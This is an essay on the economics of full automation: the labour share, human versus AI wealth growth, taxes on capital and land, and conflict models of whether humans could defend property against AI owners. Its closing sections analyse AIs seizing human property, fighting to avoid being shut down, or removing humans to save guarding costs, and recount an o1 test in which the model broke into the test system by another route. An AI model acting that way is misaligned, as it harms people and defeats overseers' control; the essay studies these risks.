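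Tabarrok thinks people will do better than horses did. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at nearly everything horses did, while AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. Unlike horses, which can't drive tractors, people become more productive when they get better tools. People also own the machines and can spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Under full automation, a machine could drive the tractor too, so people would lose their advantage in using tools, and AI's uneven lead would no longer protect the labour share. The advantage of ownership, which Bostrom pointed out, could last longer.

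*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never traded with anyone. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage predicts gains for parties who can refuse a deal and live on what they produce alone, and horses could not refuse. The same would be true of people if AIs could take their land or force them to work, so even the modest gains the principle predicts depend on the political test.

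### Customers who want a human

Wages could make up a lasting share of output if Restrepo is wrong to assume that enough computation can replace any worker. Some customers may want a service because a human provides it. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the part of the economy that meets this demand the relational sector. He includes artists, teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy, guides and hospitality workers. A doctor would belong to it even if machines did all her paperwork and diagnosis, as long as patients would pay more to hear the result from her.

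Imas expects this sector to grow as machines make other things cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their rising incomes on other things. He cites an estimate that this effect of rising incomes explains more than 75% of the historical movement of spending and work between farming, manufacturing and services. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on services with a human element. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

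Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. They varied the role of AI and the number of copies. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21% to one made by AI. Imas thinks bidders see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. If so, human work could become a better status symbol as machines improve.

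Even a mild taste for human work could in theory take over the economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Trammell, gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

*u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)*

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction in total, and human services at most one. The number of people limits the supply of human services, so *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows. Prices follow the value of the last unit bought. People spend 9% of their money on human services at *K* = 1, 52% at *K* = 5, and 99% at *K* = 10, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

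Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because a larger *K* in the formula only means more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would end up spending everything on singers. Instead people invented cars and telephones, and singers still earn a tiny share of output. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% now, because other firms kept inventing new drinks. Advanced AI could invent new goods much faster than people have.

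Human services also take up the buyer's time. Trammell suspects that people will eventually prefer driverless taxis to human drivers even when the human's ride is free, and that an evening at a concert will have to compete with far more impressive entertainment. Human labour also wouldn't be the only thing in short supply, and rich buyers could compete for beaches, historical artefacts or military power instead.

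Imas concedes that the labour share may fall. He maintains that it will remain substantial, and points to how much time and money billionaires spend on handmade clothes, art and other people's attention. In a comment under the essay, Trammell replied that the spending of today's rich shows only what people would choose from today's goods. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer since then without spending a noticeable share of its income on them. Past spending supports Trammell's reply, which still leaves room for a share as low as 1%.­

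Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation currently equal less than 0.6% of US GDP, according to the Forethought essay. If only those jobs survived and their share stayed the same, work would bring in a little over half of the 1%. Adding teachers, nurses and waiters would raise the figure a great deal, and Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such fields. But machines can't do those jobs today, so the number of people in them is a poor guide to how many customers would later pay extra for a human. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to estimate this, and that someone would have to measure what people would pay to keep a human in each task.

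A few people, such as famous performers, might also earn most of whatever labour share survived. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income near full automation shrinks in step with the number of jobs humans still fill, but pay per remaining job need not fall.

### Who the customers would be

People can pay one another only out of their incomes, and under full automation those incomes have to start somewhere. Suppose humans spend a fraction *m* of their income on human services, and AIs that own property spend a fraction *n* of theirs. Human wages, as a share of output, are then

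*w = mh + n(1 − h)*

where *h* is again the human share. Let *p* be the share of output that humans receive from property and from transfers paid by non-human owners, so that *h = w + p*. If AIs buy nothing from people, *n* is zero and the human share is

*h = p / (1 − m)*

The human share, *h*, is twice *p* if people spend half their income on one another's services, and ten times *p* if they spend 90%. They spend the rest in the machine economy, which they can keep doing only as long as property or transfers bring the same amount back, so *h* is zero if *p* is zero.

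If AIs spent 1% of their income on human services, humans would receive at least 1% of output even if they owned nothing. But Imas told Patel he saw no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. Patel described a machine economy that builds factories and does research for itself, with no demand for human baristas.

Even human owners might not buy much human work. Trammell argued in the same conversation that people who always want more capital will save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. The labour share would then depend mainly on what they buy, which might be almost entirely more machines. As long as these owners are human, their income still counts towards the human share, although other people may receive little of it. If the owners are AIs that hire no humans, a hundredfold fall in *p* means a hundredfold fall in the human share, however much of their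 income people spend on each other's work.

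## Human savings when AIs also own capital

Suppose for now that humans earn no wages and receive no transfers, and that the law protects human and AI property equally. Some writers doubt that the law would do this. Under these assumptions, how long the human share lasts depends on how fast human wealth grows compared with AI wealth.

### How fast a share shrinks

An owner's wealth grows by what it earns, less whatever the owner consumes or pays in tax. If *r* is the yearly return, *c* is consumption and *τ* is tax, all as fractions of wealth, the growth rate is

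*g = r − c − τ*

Someone who earns 8% on her wealth, spends 3% and pays 1% in tax gets 4% richer each year. Let *H* be the total wealth of humans and *A* the total wealth of AIs, growing at rates *g_H* and *g_A*. After *t* years the ratio between them is

*H/A = (H₀/A₀) e^(−(g_A − g_H)t)*

where *H₀* and *A₀* are the starting amounts. If humans own 90% of all wealth, they own nine times as much as AIs. If they own 1%, they own one ninety-ninth as much. To get from one to the other the ratio has to fall by a factor of 891, whose natural logarithm is about 6.8. At a gap of 2 percentage points a year this takes 6.8/0.02, or about 340 years, and at 20 points it takes 34.

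| Gap in growth rates, in points a year | Years for the human share to fall from 90% to 50% | From 90% to 10% | From 90% to 1% | From 90% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 440 | 880 | 1,360 | 2,280 |
| 2 | 110 | 220 | 340 | 570 |
| 5 | 44 | 88 | 136 | 228 |
| 20 | 11 | 22 | 34 | 57 |

The same difference in saving rates creates a larger gap in wealth growth when returns are higher. Suppose AIs reinvest everything they earn and humans reinvest 90%. If both earn 5%, AI wealth grows half a percentage point faster than human wealth. If both earn 30%, it grows 3 points faster, so the human share shrinks six times as fast.

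These are shares of wealth, which match shares of property income only if everyone earns the same return. If humans own 10% of all capital but earn half the return that AIs do, they receive about 5% of property income.

### What humans could spend

The human share of wealth holds steady only if human wealth grows as fast as all wealth together. If total wealth grows at rate *g*, the most that humans can spend each year is therefore

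*c = r_H − τ_H − g*

where *r_H* and *τ_H* are the return and the tax on human wealth. If humans earn 30%, pay no tax, and total wealth grows by 28%, they can spend 2% of their wealth a year, which is a fifteenth of their income. If they earn only 27%, they lose ground even if they spend nothing. And if AIs earn the same return as humans and reinvest all of it, any human spending at all reduces the human share.

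In the last case, savers can still keep a lasting share of world wealth if their spending does not grow along with their wealth. Suppose a woman has $1 million, earns 30% a year, and wants to spend $30,000 a year forever. She can set aside $100,000 to pay for this and reinvest everything that the other $900,000 earns. The $900,000 then grows as fast as the AIs' wealth, so she never loses more than a tenth of her original share. If she instead spends 3% of her wealth every year, she also spends $30,000 in the first year, but her share halves every 23 years.

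Humans could keep most of their share if they held their spending to a fixed level and earned the same returns as AIs, though neither would be easy.

### Why some owners pull ahead

Trammell and Patel worked out what follows from such differences among human owners, starting from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When production needed workers, extra capital soon lost value, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. They compare capitalists to owners of desert oases who dig until water is so plentiful and its price so low that they earn less than before, and the benefit goes to the people who drink it. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour,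 which supports their view, at least for the United States.

Once machines can do all the work, this correction stops. New machines no longer need more workers to run them, so they stay useful as their number grows, and capital's share of income rises to 100%. Piketty would then be right about the future, and nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when full automation began, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who saved the most and invested for the highest long-run growth.

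Rich investors can earn higher returns partly because some investments have fixed costs. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Young companies also do much of their growing while private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep rising if firms' value lies increasingly in secret technology, which small investors can't assess.

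A reader of their essay objected that AIs, not rich humans, would have this advantage. Rapid change creates new forms of capital, and AIs would be the first to know which ones are worth owning. Investors who don't know what to pick can buy a little of everything, but only if everything is for sale. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Patel pointed out that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires by now if they could have held the whole economy, but index funds did not exist. Trammell thought holding the whole economy was still fairly easy today. Leaving out the smallest firms, private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of American firms, and he expected even OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. If he is right, ordinary owners could earn close to the average return and keep their share despite competing with better-informed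 AIs, as long as they didn't spend much.

Humans would also have to take the right amount of risk. Suppose an investment either triples within a year or becomes worthless, with equal odds. In the long run, someone who stakes a tenth of her wealth on it every year and keeps the rest in cash grows about 4% richer a year. Someone who stakes a quarter grows about 6% richer, and someone who stakes half doesn't grow richer at all. Staking a quarter follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. If humans staked a tenth and AIs staked a quarter, the human share of wealth would fall from 90% to 1% in about 330 years, even if neither group spent anything.

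Families that save patiently have not come to own most of the world's wealth so far. Imas told Patel that rich industrialists usually build libraries and buy things, because people accumulate wealth partly to win admiration. Trammell answered that some people do seem to want wealth without limit, and that their fortunes shrank because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. An AI need not die or have heirs, and Trammell and Patel think it may be able to commit itself to a plan much more easily. Patel added that selection favours whatever grows. Even if most AIs had modest aims and spent freely, a few that only accumulated would eventually hold most AI wealth, so humans have to match the rate at which the thriftiest AIs' wealth grows.

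Human institutions could copy this behaviour, but the law sometimes forbids it. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel call this minimum close to meaningless in a world where interest rates are many times higher. A foundation would still grow very fast in such a world, but its wealth would halve every 14 years relative to that of an AI that earned the same return and spent nothing.

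### Which humans would own the human share

Humans as a whole could keep a large share of wealth while most humans' share falls to almost nothing, because selection for thrift also works among humans. Suppose AIs own 10% of the world, a small group of very thrifty humans owns another 10%, and everyone else owns 80%. The thrifty humans' wealth grows as fast as the AIs', and everyone else's grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly. After two centuries, the group that started with 80% owns about 0.02% of the world, even though humans together still own half.

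Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. If humans kept 1% of world output and divided it the way Americans divide their shares, the poorer half would together receive 0.01% of world output.

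The kinds of property that people own make this worse. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A house in Kansas City doesn't help produce robots or computing power, and the very rich won't compete to buy it. Its owner doesn't hold much land either. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but most of that price is for the building or for being close to other people.

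Even if everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with cheap labour. On the podcast, Trammell advised these countries to start buying into the world economy now, through national funds or subsidies for citizens who invest.

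### Two economies side by side

Growiec and colleagues consider AIs that are owners themselves. A company's managers might let its AI control the company's income because rivals that do so earn more. The AI might also gain legal personhood, act through humans who sign on its behalf, or take control. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes another route, in which AI agents have their own cryptographic wallets, own assets and make binding agreements without a human operator.

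In the model, production needs hardware, such as computers and robots, and human or AI intelligence to run it. AI software can spread to any hardware that will run it, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Hardware's share of income rises to one, and the shares of human work and AI software both fall to zero. This would limit any advantage AIs might have over human savers from being paid for their work. It also suggests that humans should own data centres and robots instead of AI models.

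The advice to own scarce inputs may not hold for every kind of hardware, because owning an input protects humans only while it stays scarce. In simulations in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026), income from a fixed stock of computers fell from 64 units to almost nothing when better technology let each computer do more and demand for the product stayed fixed. When computing capacity put a hard limit on output and buyers wanted more, income from that capacity rose from 446 units to 607.

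The forecast by Growiec and colleagues that humans will be left with the stagnant part of a dual economy depends on keeping the two parts separate. In their equations all physical capital earns the same rent, so a human who bought a data centre and leased it to an AI would earn what an AI owner earns. The human share would then depend only on how much each side spent. A law or custom that kept human money out of AI firms would do more damage to that share than fast AI growth would. Inequality among humans might fall in the dual economy, however, because the people left in the stagnant part would again live partly on their own work.

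In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, the economists Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman study when automation can pay for itself. Their model economy has three inputs: physical capital, human labour and artificial labour, which does the work of people but which investors can own and expand like machines. Recipients of each kind of income save a fixed fraction of it. Breakaway occurs when savings from capital and artificial labour income cover all the investment that automation needs, without workers' savings. That investment includes replacing old machines, improving AI and automating further tasks.

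Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 50 go to workers and 50 to the owners of capital and artificial labour. Automation needs 30 units of investment a year, and the owners save half of their income. They provide 25, so the other 5 must come from workers. Now suppose further automation lowers output to 95 but also cuts wages to 30. The owners receive 65 and save 32.5, which is enough. Edhan and Hellman prove that, in general, automation can become self-financing even while it makes the economy slightly smaller, because it moves income to people who reinvest it. They also find that investors who look ahead would start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings were still useful.

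The model doesn't distinguish human owners from AI owners, so breakaway doesn't by itself reduce the human share. People who already hold shares could keep their returns. But before breakaway, anyone who wants more automation has to offer human workers a good return on their savings. Afterwards, AI firms could refuse human investment and still grow, and people who don't already own shares might find no worthwhile investments.

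### Human owners and AI managers

This dilution could not happen if AIs could own nothing, and the only question would be how people divided the output among themselves. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes such a system. It would record what software, robots, data and workers each contribute to a task, without making any AI a legal person, and put part of the gains into a public fund that pays dividends to citizens.

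But humans may benefit little from capital they legally own. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes large technology companies as forerunners of independent AI agents. These companies absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves and accumulate wealth, while their shareholders have very little control. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers an AI industry owned by a few humans who already have nearly everything they want and reinvest almost all the profits. Official statistics would show humans receiving all of the world's income, although almost none of it would go to human consumption.

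Humans might also own capital and let AIs manage it. Trammell and Patel expect that the best AI advisers will eventually do all the investing, and that clients with equal budgets will get equally good advice. If the advice is honest, the fee is the only remaining source of the difference in returns that worried Bostrom. A fee of 1% of assets a year halves a client's relative wealth in about 70 years.

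Dishonest or defective managers are a bigger problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes Ely and Szentes's model of this problem, in which machines can either make goods for humans or copy themselves, and some mutant machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably tell the mutants from machines that work well, prices stop directing resources to where they are most useful. Similarly, a fund might report excellent growth for decades while its managers used the assets to build more managers, and clients would find out only when they tried to withdraw a large sum.

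### When land and energy become too dear

The woman who lived on $30,000 a year needed prices to stay the same, but land rents may rise. If land's share of world income is constant, total land rents grow as fast as the economy, and so does the rent on a typical plot. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and a family's income by 10%, both compounded continuously, and rent takes 1% of that income at first. Rent then takes all of it after 23 years, even though the family's income, measured in other goods, has grown about tenfold.

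*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) builds this competition into a growth model. Humans consume food and housing, machines consume electricity and hardware, and both depend on resources that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. In the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek predicts that superintelligent machines or enhanced humans will command a growing share of scarce resources and push most people below subsistence. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz describe a related result in *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*. They call it the "Return of Scarcity", in which real wages fall and the owners of land and similar resources take all the gains from progress.

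However, rents don't have to rise. In Song's model, people can use a basic resource directly or turn it into automated goods. If automation reduces the total amount of the resource used for those goods, more is left to compete for land, and rents rise. If the goods become so attractive that people put more of the resource into them, rents fall. Low prices for robots or software are therefore not enough to predict whether rents will rise or fall. If new uses for computing power kept appearing in an AI economy, land might stay cheap for a long time, at least until the computers needed the space.

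Song also derives how much of the land each group gets to use. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and spends a fraction *δ* of whatever remains after buying automated goods on land. Then a group's share of land use is

*u = (1 − δ)μ + δε*

where *μ* is its share of purchasing power before any income from land, and *ε* is its share of land ownership. Let *δ* be one half. Humans with 1% of purchasing power and no land could use 0.5% of the land. If they owned a fifth of it, they could use 10.5% and rent out the rest. Land would protect people better than an equally valuable pile of other assets if they were worried about rents, although a family that sold its farm at a high price and spent the money would lose the protection for good.

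### Taxes on capital, consumption and land

Governments could use taxes to change the growth rates. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital in every country, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They concede that it would slow growth and that capital would flee any country that acted alone. If two countries start with equal capital, and investors put all new money into the one with lower taxes, that country will eventually have twice as much capital as the other. This takes about a decade when returns are 5%, and a single year when returns are 100%. A tax haven might soon outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it.

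Albrecht thinks such a tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they save less until the pre-tax return has risen enough to make up for the tax. Firms then use less capital, and wages fall. International agreement doesn't help, because people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of moving it abroad. His objection matters during a long transition but matters less once wages have disappeared, and it may not apply to an AI that accumulates capital at any rate of return.

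A tax on consumption avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize saving. Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as the main tax for as long as humans are the main consumers. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be efficient if the revenue were paid back in equal amounts. But it wouldn't stop capital ownership from becoming more concentrated, and it would raise almost nothing from AIs that reinvested all their income.

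A land tax can't reduce the supply of land or drive it abroad. If governments taxed away everything that natural resources earn and paid it to humans, humans would receive the same 5% of output as if they owned the resources. People who lived on their own land and had little other income might have to sell it if they didn't receive their share of the proceeds.

How governments pay out the money also matters. Imas told Patel that he worries about a population living on cheques that the next government can stop. He said shares would give people property of their own. Trammell suggested a broad tax whose proceeds buy shares for everybody. But people could then sell their shares and spend the money, so Growiec and colleagues think the shares should be non-transferable.

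Very low rates could be enough to stop dilution. Suppose that without taxes human wealth would grow more slowly than AI wealth by a gap of *d* a year. The government taxes all wealth, human and AI, at rate *τ*, and humans invest the proceeds on top of what they already save. As the human share shrinks, these payments become larger relative to human wealth, and the share stops falling when it reaches

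*s = τ / d*

Keeping the human share of wealth at 1% requires a yearly tax of 0.05% if the gap is 5 points and 0.2% if it is 20 points.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the best tax rate for a more extreme case, in which one AI owns all capital and humans live entirely on what the government collects from it in tax. Taxing more now leaves less capital to grow, so the best rate depends on how impatient people are. In the simplest version, it equals the rate at which humans discount the future, about 4% a year. The tax applies to the capital as well as the income from it. If 100 units of capital become 120 in a year after the AI has paid for its own projects, humans receive 4.8 units, about a quarter of the increase, and the capital still grows by 15%. With a different assumption about how people weigh present against future consumption, the rate rises to 11% and humans receive nearly two thirds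 of the increase.

In this model, humans own nothing but keep a large, constant share of output forever, because the AI cannot hide its capital, move it or refuse to pay.

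## Whether a group with little income can defend what it owns

If AIs could refuse to pay humans, or could take what humans own, humans' prospects would look bad. Guards, weapons and computer security cost money. If a group with 1% of world income fought everyone else, and both sides spent the same share of their income on fighting, the group would be outspent 99 to 1.

Nobody gains by spending most of the world's income to capture 1% of it. Economists who study conflict assume that people buy force only as long as it gains them more than they spend. In their models, a poor group can do surprisingly well against a rich one but does badly against a group that is much better at fighting.

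### A fight over the poor side's property

The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models in which two sides buy arms and each side's chance of winning depends on how much both have bought. In the simplest one, a side with three quarters of the arms wins three quarters of the time. One side's arms can also count for more than the other's, as when a defender holds a fortress. For an owner defending property worth *V*, the chance of keeping it is then

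*p = x / (x + θy)*

Here *x* is what the owner spends, *y* is what the attacker spends, and *θ* is how effective a dollar of attack is compared with a dollar of defence. Neither side gets its money back, whoever wins. Each therefore raises its spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Both end up spending the same amount,

*x = y = θV / (1 + θ)²*

and the owner keeps the property with probability 1/(1 + *θ*).

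If the two sides are equally effective, each spends a quarter of the property's value, *V*, and the owner keeps the property half the time. The attacker's income makes no difference, because the prize is only as large as the owner's holdings. Suppose the property is worth $100 and each side has spent $25. An attacker who tripled his spending to $75 would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 75%, so he would spend an extra $50 for an expected gain of $25.

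If the attacker's spending is 100 times as effective, each side spends about 1% of *V* and the owner keeps the property about 1% of the time. The owner spends little because defence is nearly hopeless. She would have to spend almost as much as the property is worth to restore even odds against an attacker who spends 1% of *V*.

| Effectiveness of attack compared with defence (*θ*) | Spending by each side, as a share of *V* | Owner's chance of keeping the property | Attacker's expected profit, as a share of *V* |
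|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 91% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98% |

So the gap in capability matters more than the gap in income. Herschel Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001), derives the same formula from a richer model, where two sides divide their time between producing, defending their own claims and challenging each other's. The security of a claim depends only on *θ*, not on how much property each side claims. Grossman considers only values below 1, where defence has the advantage. He also notes that *θ* reflects institutions as well as weapons, since a legal title or a custom of respecting claims makes property easier to defend. Humans might therefore lower *θ* more by keeping the courts working than by buying arms, at least while AIs obey the courts.

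The figure of 100 is only an illustration. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas even for ordinary wars, and there has been no war between humans and advanced AIs from which to estimate one.

### When a tight budget matters

An owner who faces an equally effective attacker wants to spend a quarter of *V* on defence, but she may not have that much to spend. Suppose humans own property worth $10 trillion that earns $1 trillion a year, and have no other income. They would want to spend $2.5 trillion on defence. If they can't borrow or sell anything during the fight, they can spend at most $1 trillion in the first year.

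When the owner can afford only a fraction *b* of *V*, less than she would choose to spend, and the attacker responds in the way that pays him best, her chance of keeping the property is

*p = √(b/θ)*

If the owner's income is 10% of the value of her property (*b* = 10%) and both sides are equally effective at fighting, she can expect to keep 32% of the property, compared with 50% if her budget were unlimited. If she also has to buy food and can spend only a tenth of her income on defence, she can expect to keep 10%. But if the attacker is 100 times as effective, she would choose to spend only 1% of the property's value (*V*) even with an unlimited budget, and she can afford that. A tight budget therefore reduces what she keeps most when the two sides are about equally good at fighting.

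The rich side's income matters when that side wants more than the property. For example, AIs might fight humans so that nobody could ever shut them down. If victory were worth 100 times as much to the AIs as the property is to the humans, the AIs would spend 100 times as much, and the humans would keep their property about 1% of the time even if both sides' arms were equally effective. A poor attacker with the same motive couldn't afford to spend that much.

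### The paradox of power

The poorer side in a conflict sometimes improves its position at the richer side's expense. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that this happens because the poorer side has more reason to fight. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the winner takes everything both have produced. Suppose one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40. Each puts 25 into arms, so together they produce 50. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect to get 25 on average. The poorer side's expected share is half, up from 40% of the initial resources, but both sides would have been better off without fighting.

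The poorer side devotes more of its resources to arms because it has more to gain from capturing the other's output than from adding to its own. But the two sides end up exactly equal only if the poorer side starts with more than a third of what the richer side has, and a group with 1% of all resources has far less than that.

Under the same equations, a group with 1 unit facing a group with 99 puts everything into arms and produces nothing. The richer group buys 9 units of arms and produces 90. The poorer group then has a 10% chance of taking all 90, which is worth 9 units on average, compared with the 1 it started with.

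Hirshleifer found that in a conflict, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if a modest lead in arms makes victory very likely. The poor side's chance falls from 10% to 3% if the odds depend on the square of each side's arms, and to below 1% if they depend on the fourth power.

Humans couldn't count on this result even in indecisive conflicts. The poor side does well because it can threaten everything the rich side owns, but humans who could only defend their homes and shares would have nothing to win. If the poor side's weapons were also a hundredth as effective as the rich side's, it would have about a 1% chance of winning and a 99% chance of losing everything, though on average it would still end up with roughly what it started with.

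Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show that less productive people can have an advantage in fighting, because they give up less output when they arm. If two sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, the productive side wins only a third of the time. They think this helps explain why kings and knights lived better than the people who did the work. Humans would be the less productive side in an AI economy, but the result assumes both sides are equally good at turning resources into arms. AIs that design better engines than humans would probably design better weapons too.

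### Making an attack unprofitable

Grossman observes that most property, from personal possessions to the land inside national borders, goes unchallenged most of the time. In his basic model, however, someone always attacks, so he considers several changes to the model that would make property fully secure.

One of them is to let the owner prepare her defences in advance. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, distinguish fortifications from offensive weapons and examine when nobody would buy weapons. In the contest over *V*, an attacker stays away if the owner has already spent at least *θV* on defences that she can't undo. Complete security therefore costs her a tenth of the property's value if attack is a tenth as effective as defence, and 100 times its value if attack is 100 times as effective. She does best to deter the attacker completely only if defence is more than twice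 as effective as attack.

Property can also be secure if starting an attack has a large fixed cost. If a raid costs a million dollars to organize, nobody will launch one to steal a car. This protects people whose holdings are small in absolute terms, but 1% of the world's property would be extremely valuable. If the economy grew a thousandfold, that share would be worth a thousand times as much, while the cost of seizing it might hardly change.

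Grossman adds that far-sighted neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly may be able to promise credibly not to attack, because anyone who breaks the promise has something to lose later. AIs that expected humans to grow weaker every year would have less and less to lose by breaking such a promise.

### Bargains that the rising side can't promise to keep

Fighting destroys things, so both sides can usually gain by agreeing on a division instead. Suppose humans had a 1% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the disputed property. On average, fighting would leave humans with 0.8% of the property's original value and the AIs with 79.2%, so both would do better with any deal that gave humans between 0.8% and 20.8%. A skilled negotiator might get humans far more than their strength would justify, but if the AIs could make a final offer, humans would get little more than 0.8%.

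Such a deal lasts only while neither side wants to change it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes what happens when one side expects to become stronger and no outside authority can enforce agreements. The rising side may want to avoid war and may offer generous terms. But once it is stronger, it can demand better terms for itself, and the other side will have to accept them. The declining side knows this, and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can arise even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions. The declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

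Suppose humans would have a 60% chance of winning a war against AIs this year but only a 10% chance in any later year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of all output. By fighting now, humans can expect 48% of output and the AIs 32%. Both would prefer to split output equally without a war. But from next year the AIs could expect 72% by fighting, so they would not accept less. Humans could then keep at most 28%, or only 8% if the AIs dictated the terms.

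The AIs can therefore credibly offer humans at most all of this year's output and 28% of each later year's. If humans discount the future at 5% a year, this offer is worth 32% of a permanent claim to all output. War is worth 48% to them, so they fight, even though an enforceable equal split would have been better for everyone.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that several apparently different causes of war depend on large, rapid shifts in power of this kind. Bargaining must break down when the shift from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, if the human chance of victory fell from 60% to 10% over ten years instead of one, the AIs could let humans have everything for the whole decade. The best credible peace would then be worth 57% of a permanent claim to all output, and humans would have no reason to fight. Slow change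 makes war less likely, but the human share still falls to 28% or less.

Property can itself be a source of power, so giving up some of it can make the rest harder to defend. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that if each small concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving way and never fights. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power sharply. Humans might therefore sell power stations and data centres to AIs for years without resistance ever seeming worthwhile.

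Fearon also suggests that the rising side could avoid war by limiting its own strength. Under the old balance-of-power system, a European power that gained territory was sometimes willing to let its rivals gain some too, so that they would have less reason to attack. AIs that feared an early war might similarly leave chip factories under human control. This would help only if the AIs couldn't easily seize the factories or build others.

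Powell describes another danger that doesn't require any shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, so removing the enemy once may be cheaper. If guarding against human sabotage cost AIs 0.1% of a constant output every year, and they discounted the future at 5% a year, all future guarding would cost them the equivalent of 2% of one year's output. A war that they expected to cost less than that would save them money. Humans too weak to win but strong enough to need guarding against could therefore be in more danger than unarmed humans.

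### Whether being small protects

Very rich AIs might not bother to take the little that humans have. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against one version of this hope, that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures all its light. Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a hole to keep Earth lit as usual would reduce the AI's income by that fraction. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77.

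Yudkowsky writes that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not send anyone $77 just because he could afford it. He would have to want to, and his wealth is almost no evidence that he does. Humans also couldn't be sure of buying sunlight, because comparative advantage doesn't imply that they could produce more with it than the AI could.

The contest model supports him on this point. An attacker who is 100 times as effective as the defender makes an expected profit of 98% of *V*, whether *V* is a tenth of the attacker's wealth or a billionth, so with that advantage even a small prize is worth taking.

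Even if many AIs had modest aims and would leave most of the Sun's light alone, Yudkowsky argues, companies would replace an easygoing AI with a more profitable one, and a lazy AI might build ambitious successors to do its work. He also points to a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another way into the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. That is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight. But his argument requires only that some AIs want it all, because the restraint of the others won't keep Earth lit unless they are willing to defend it.

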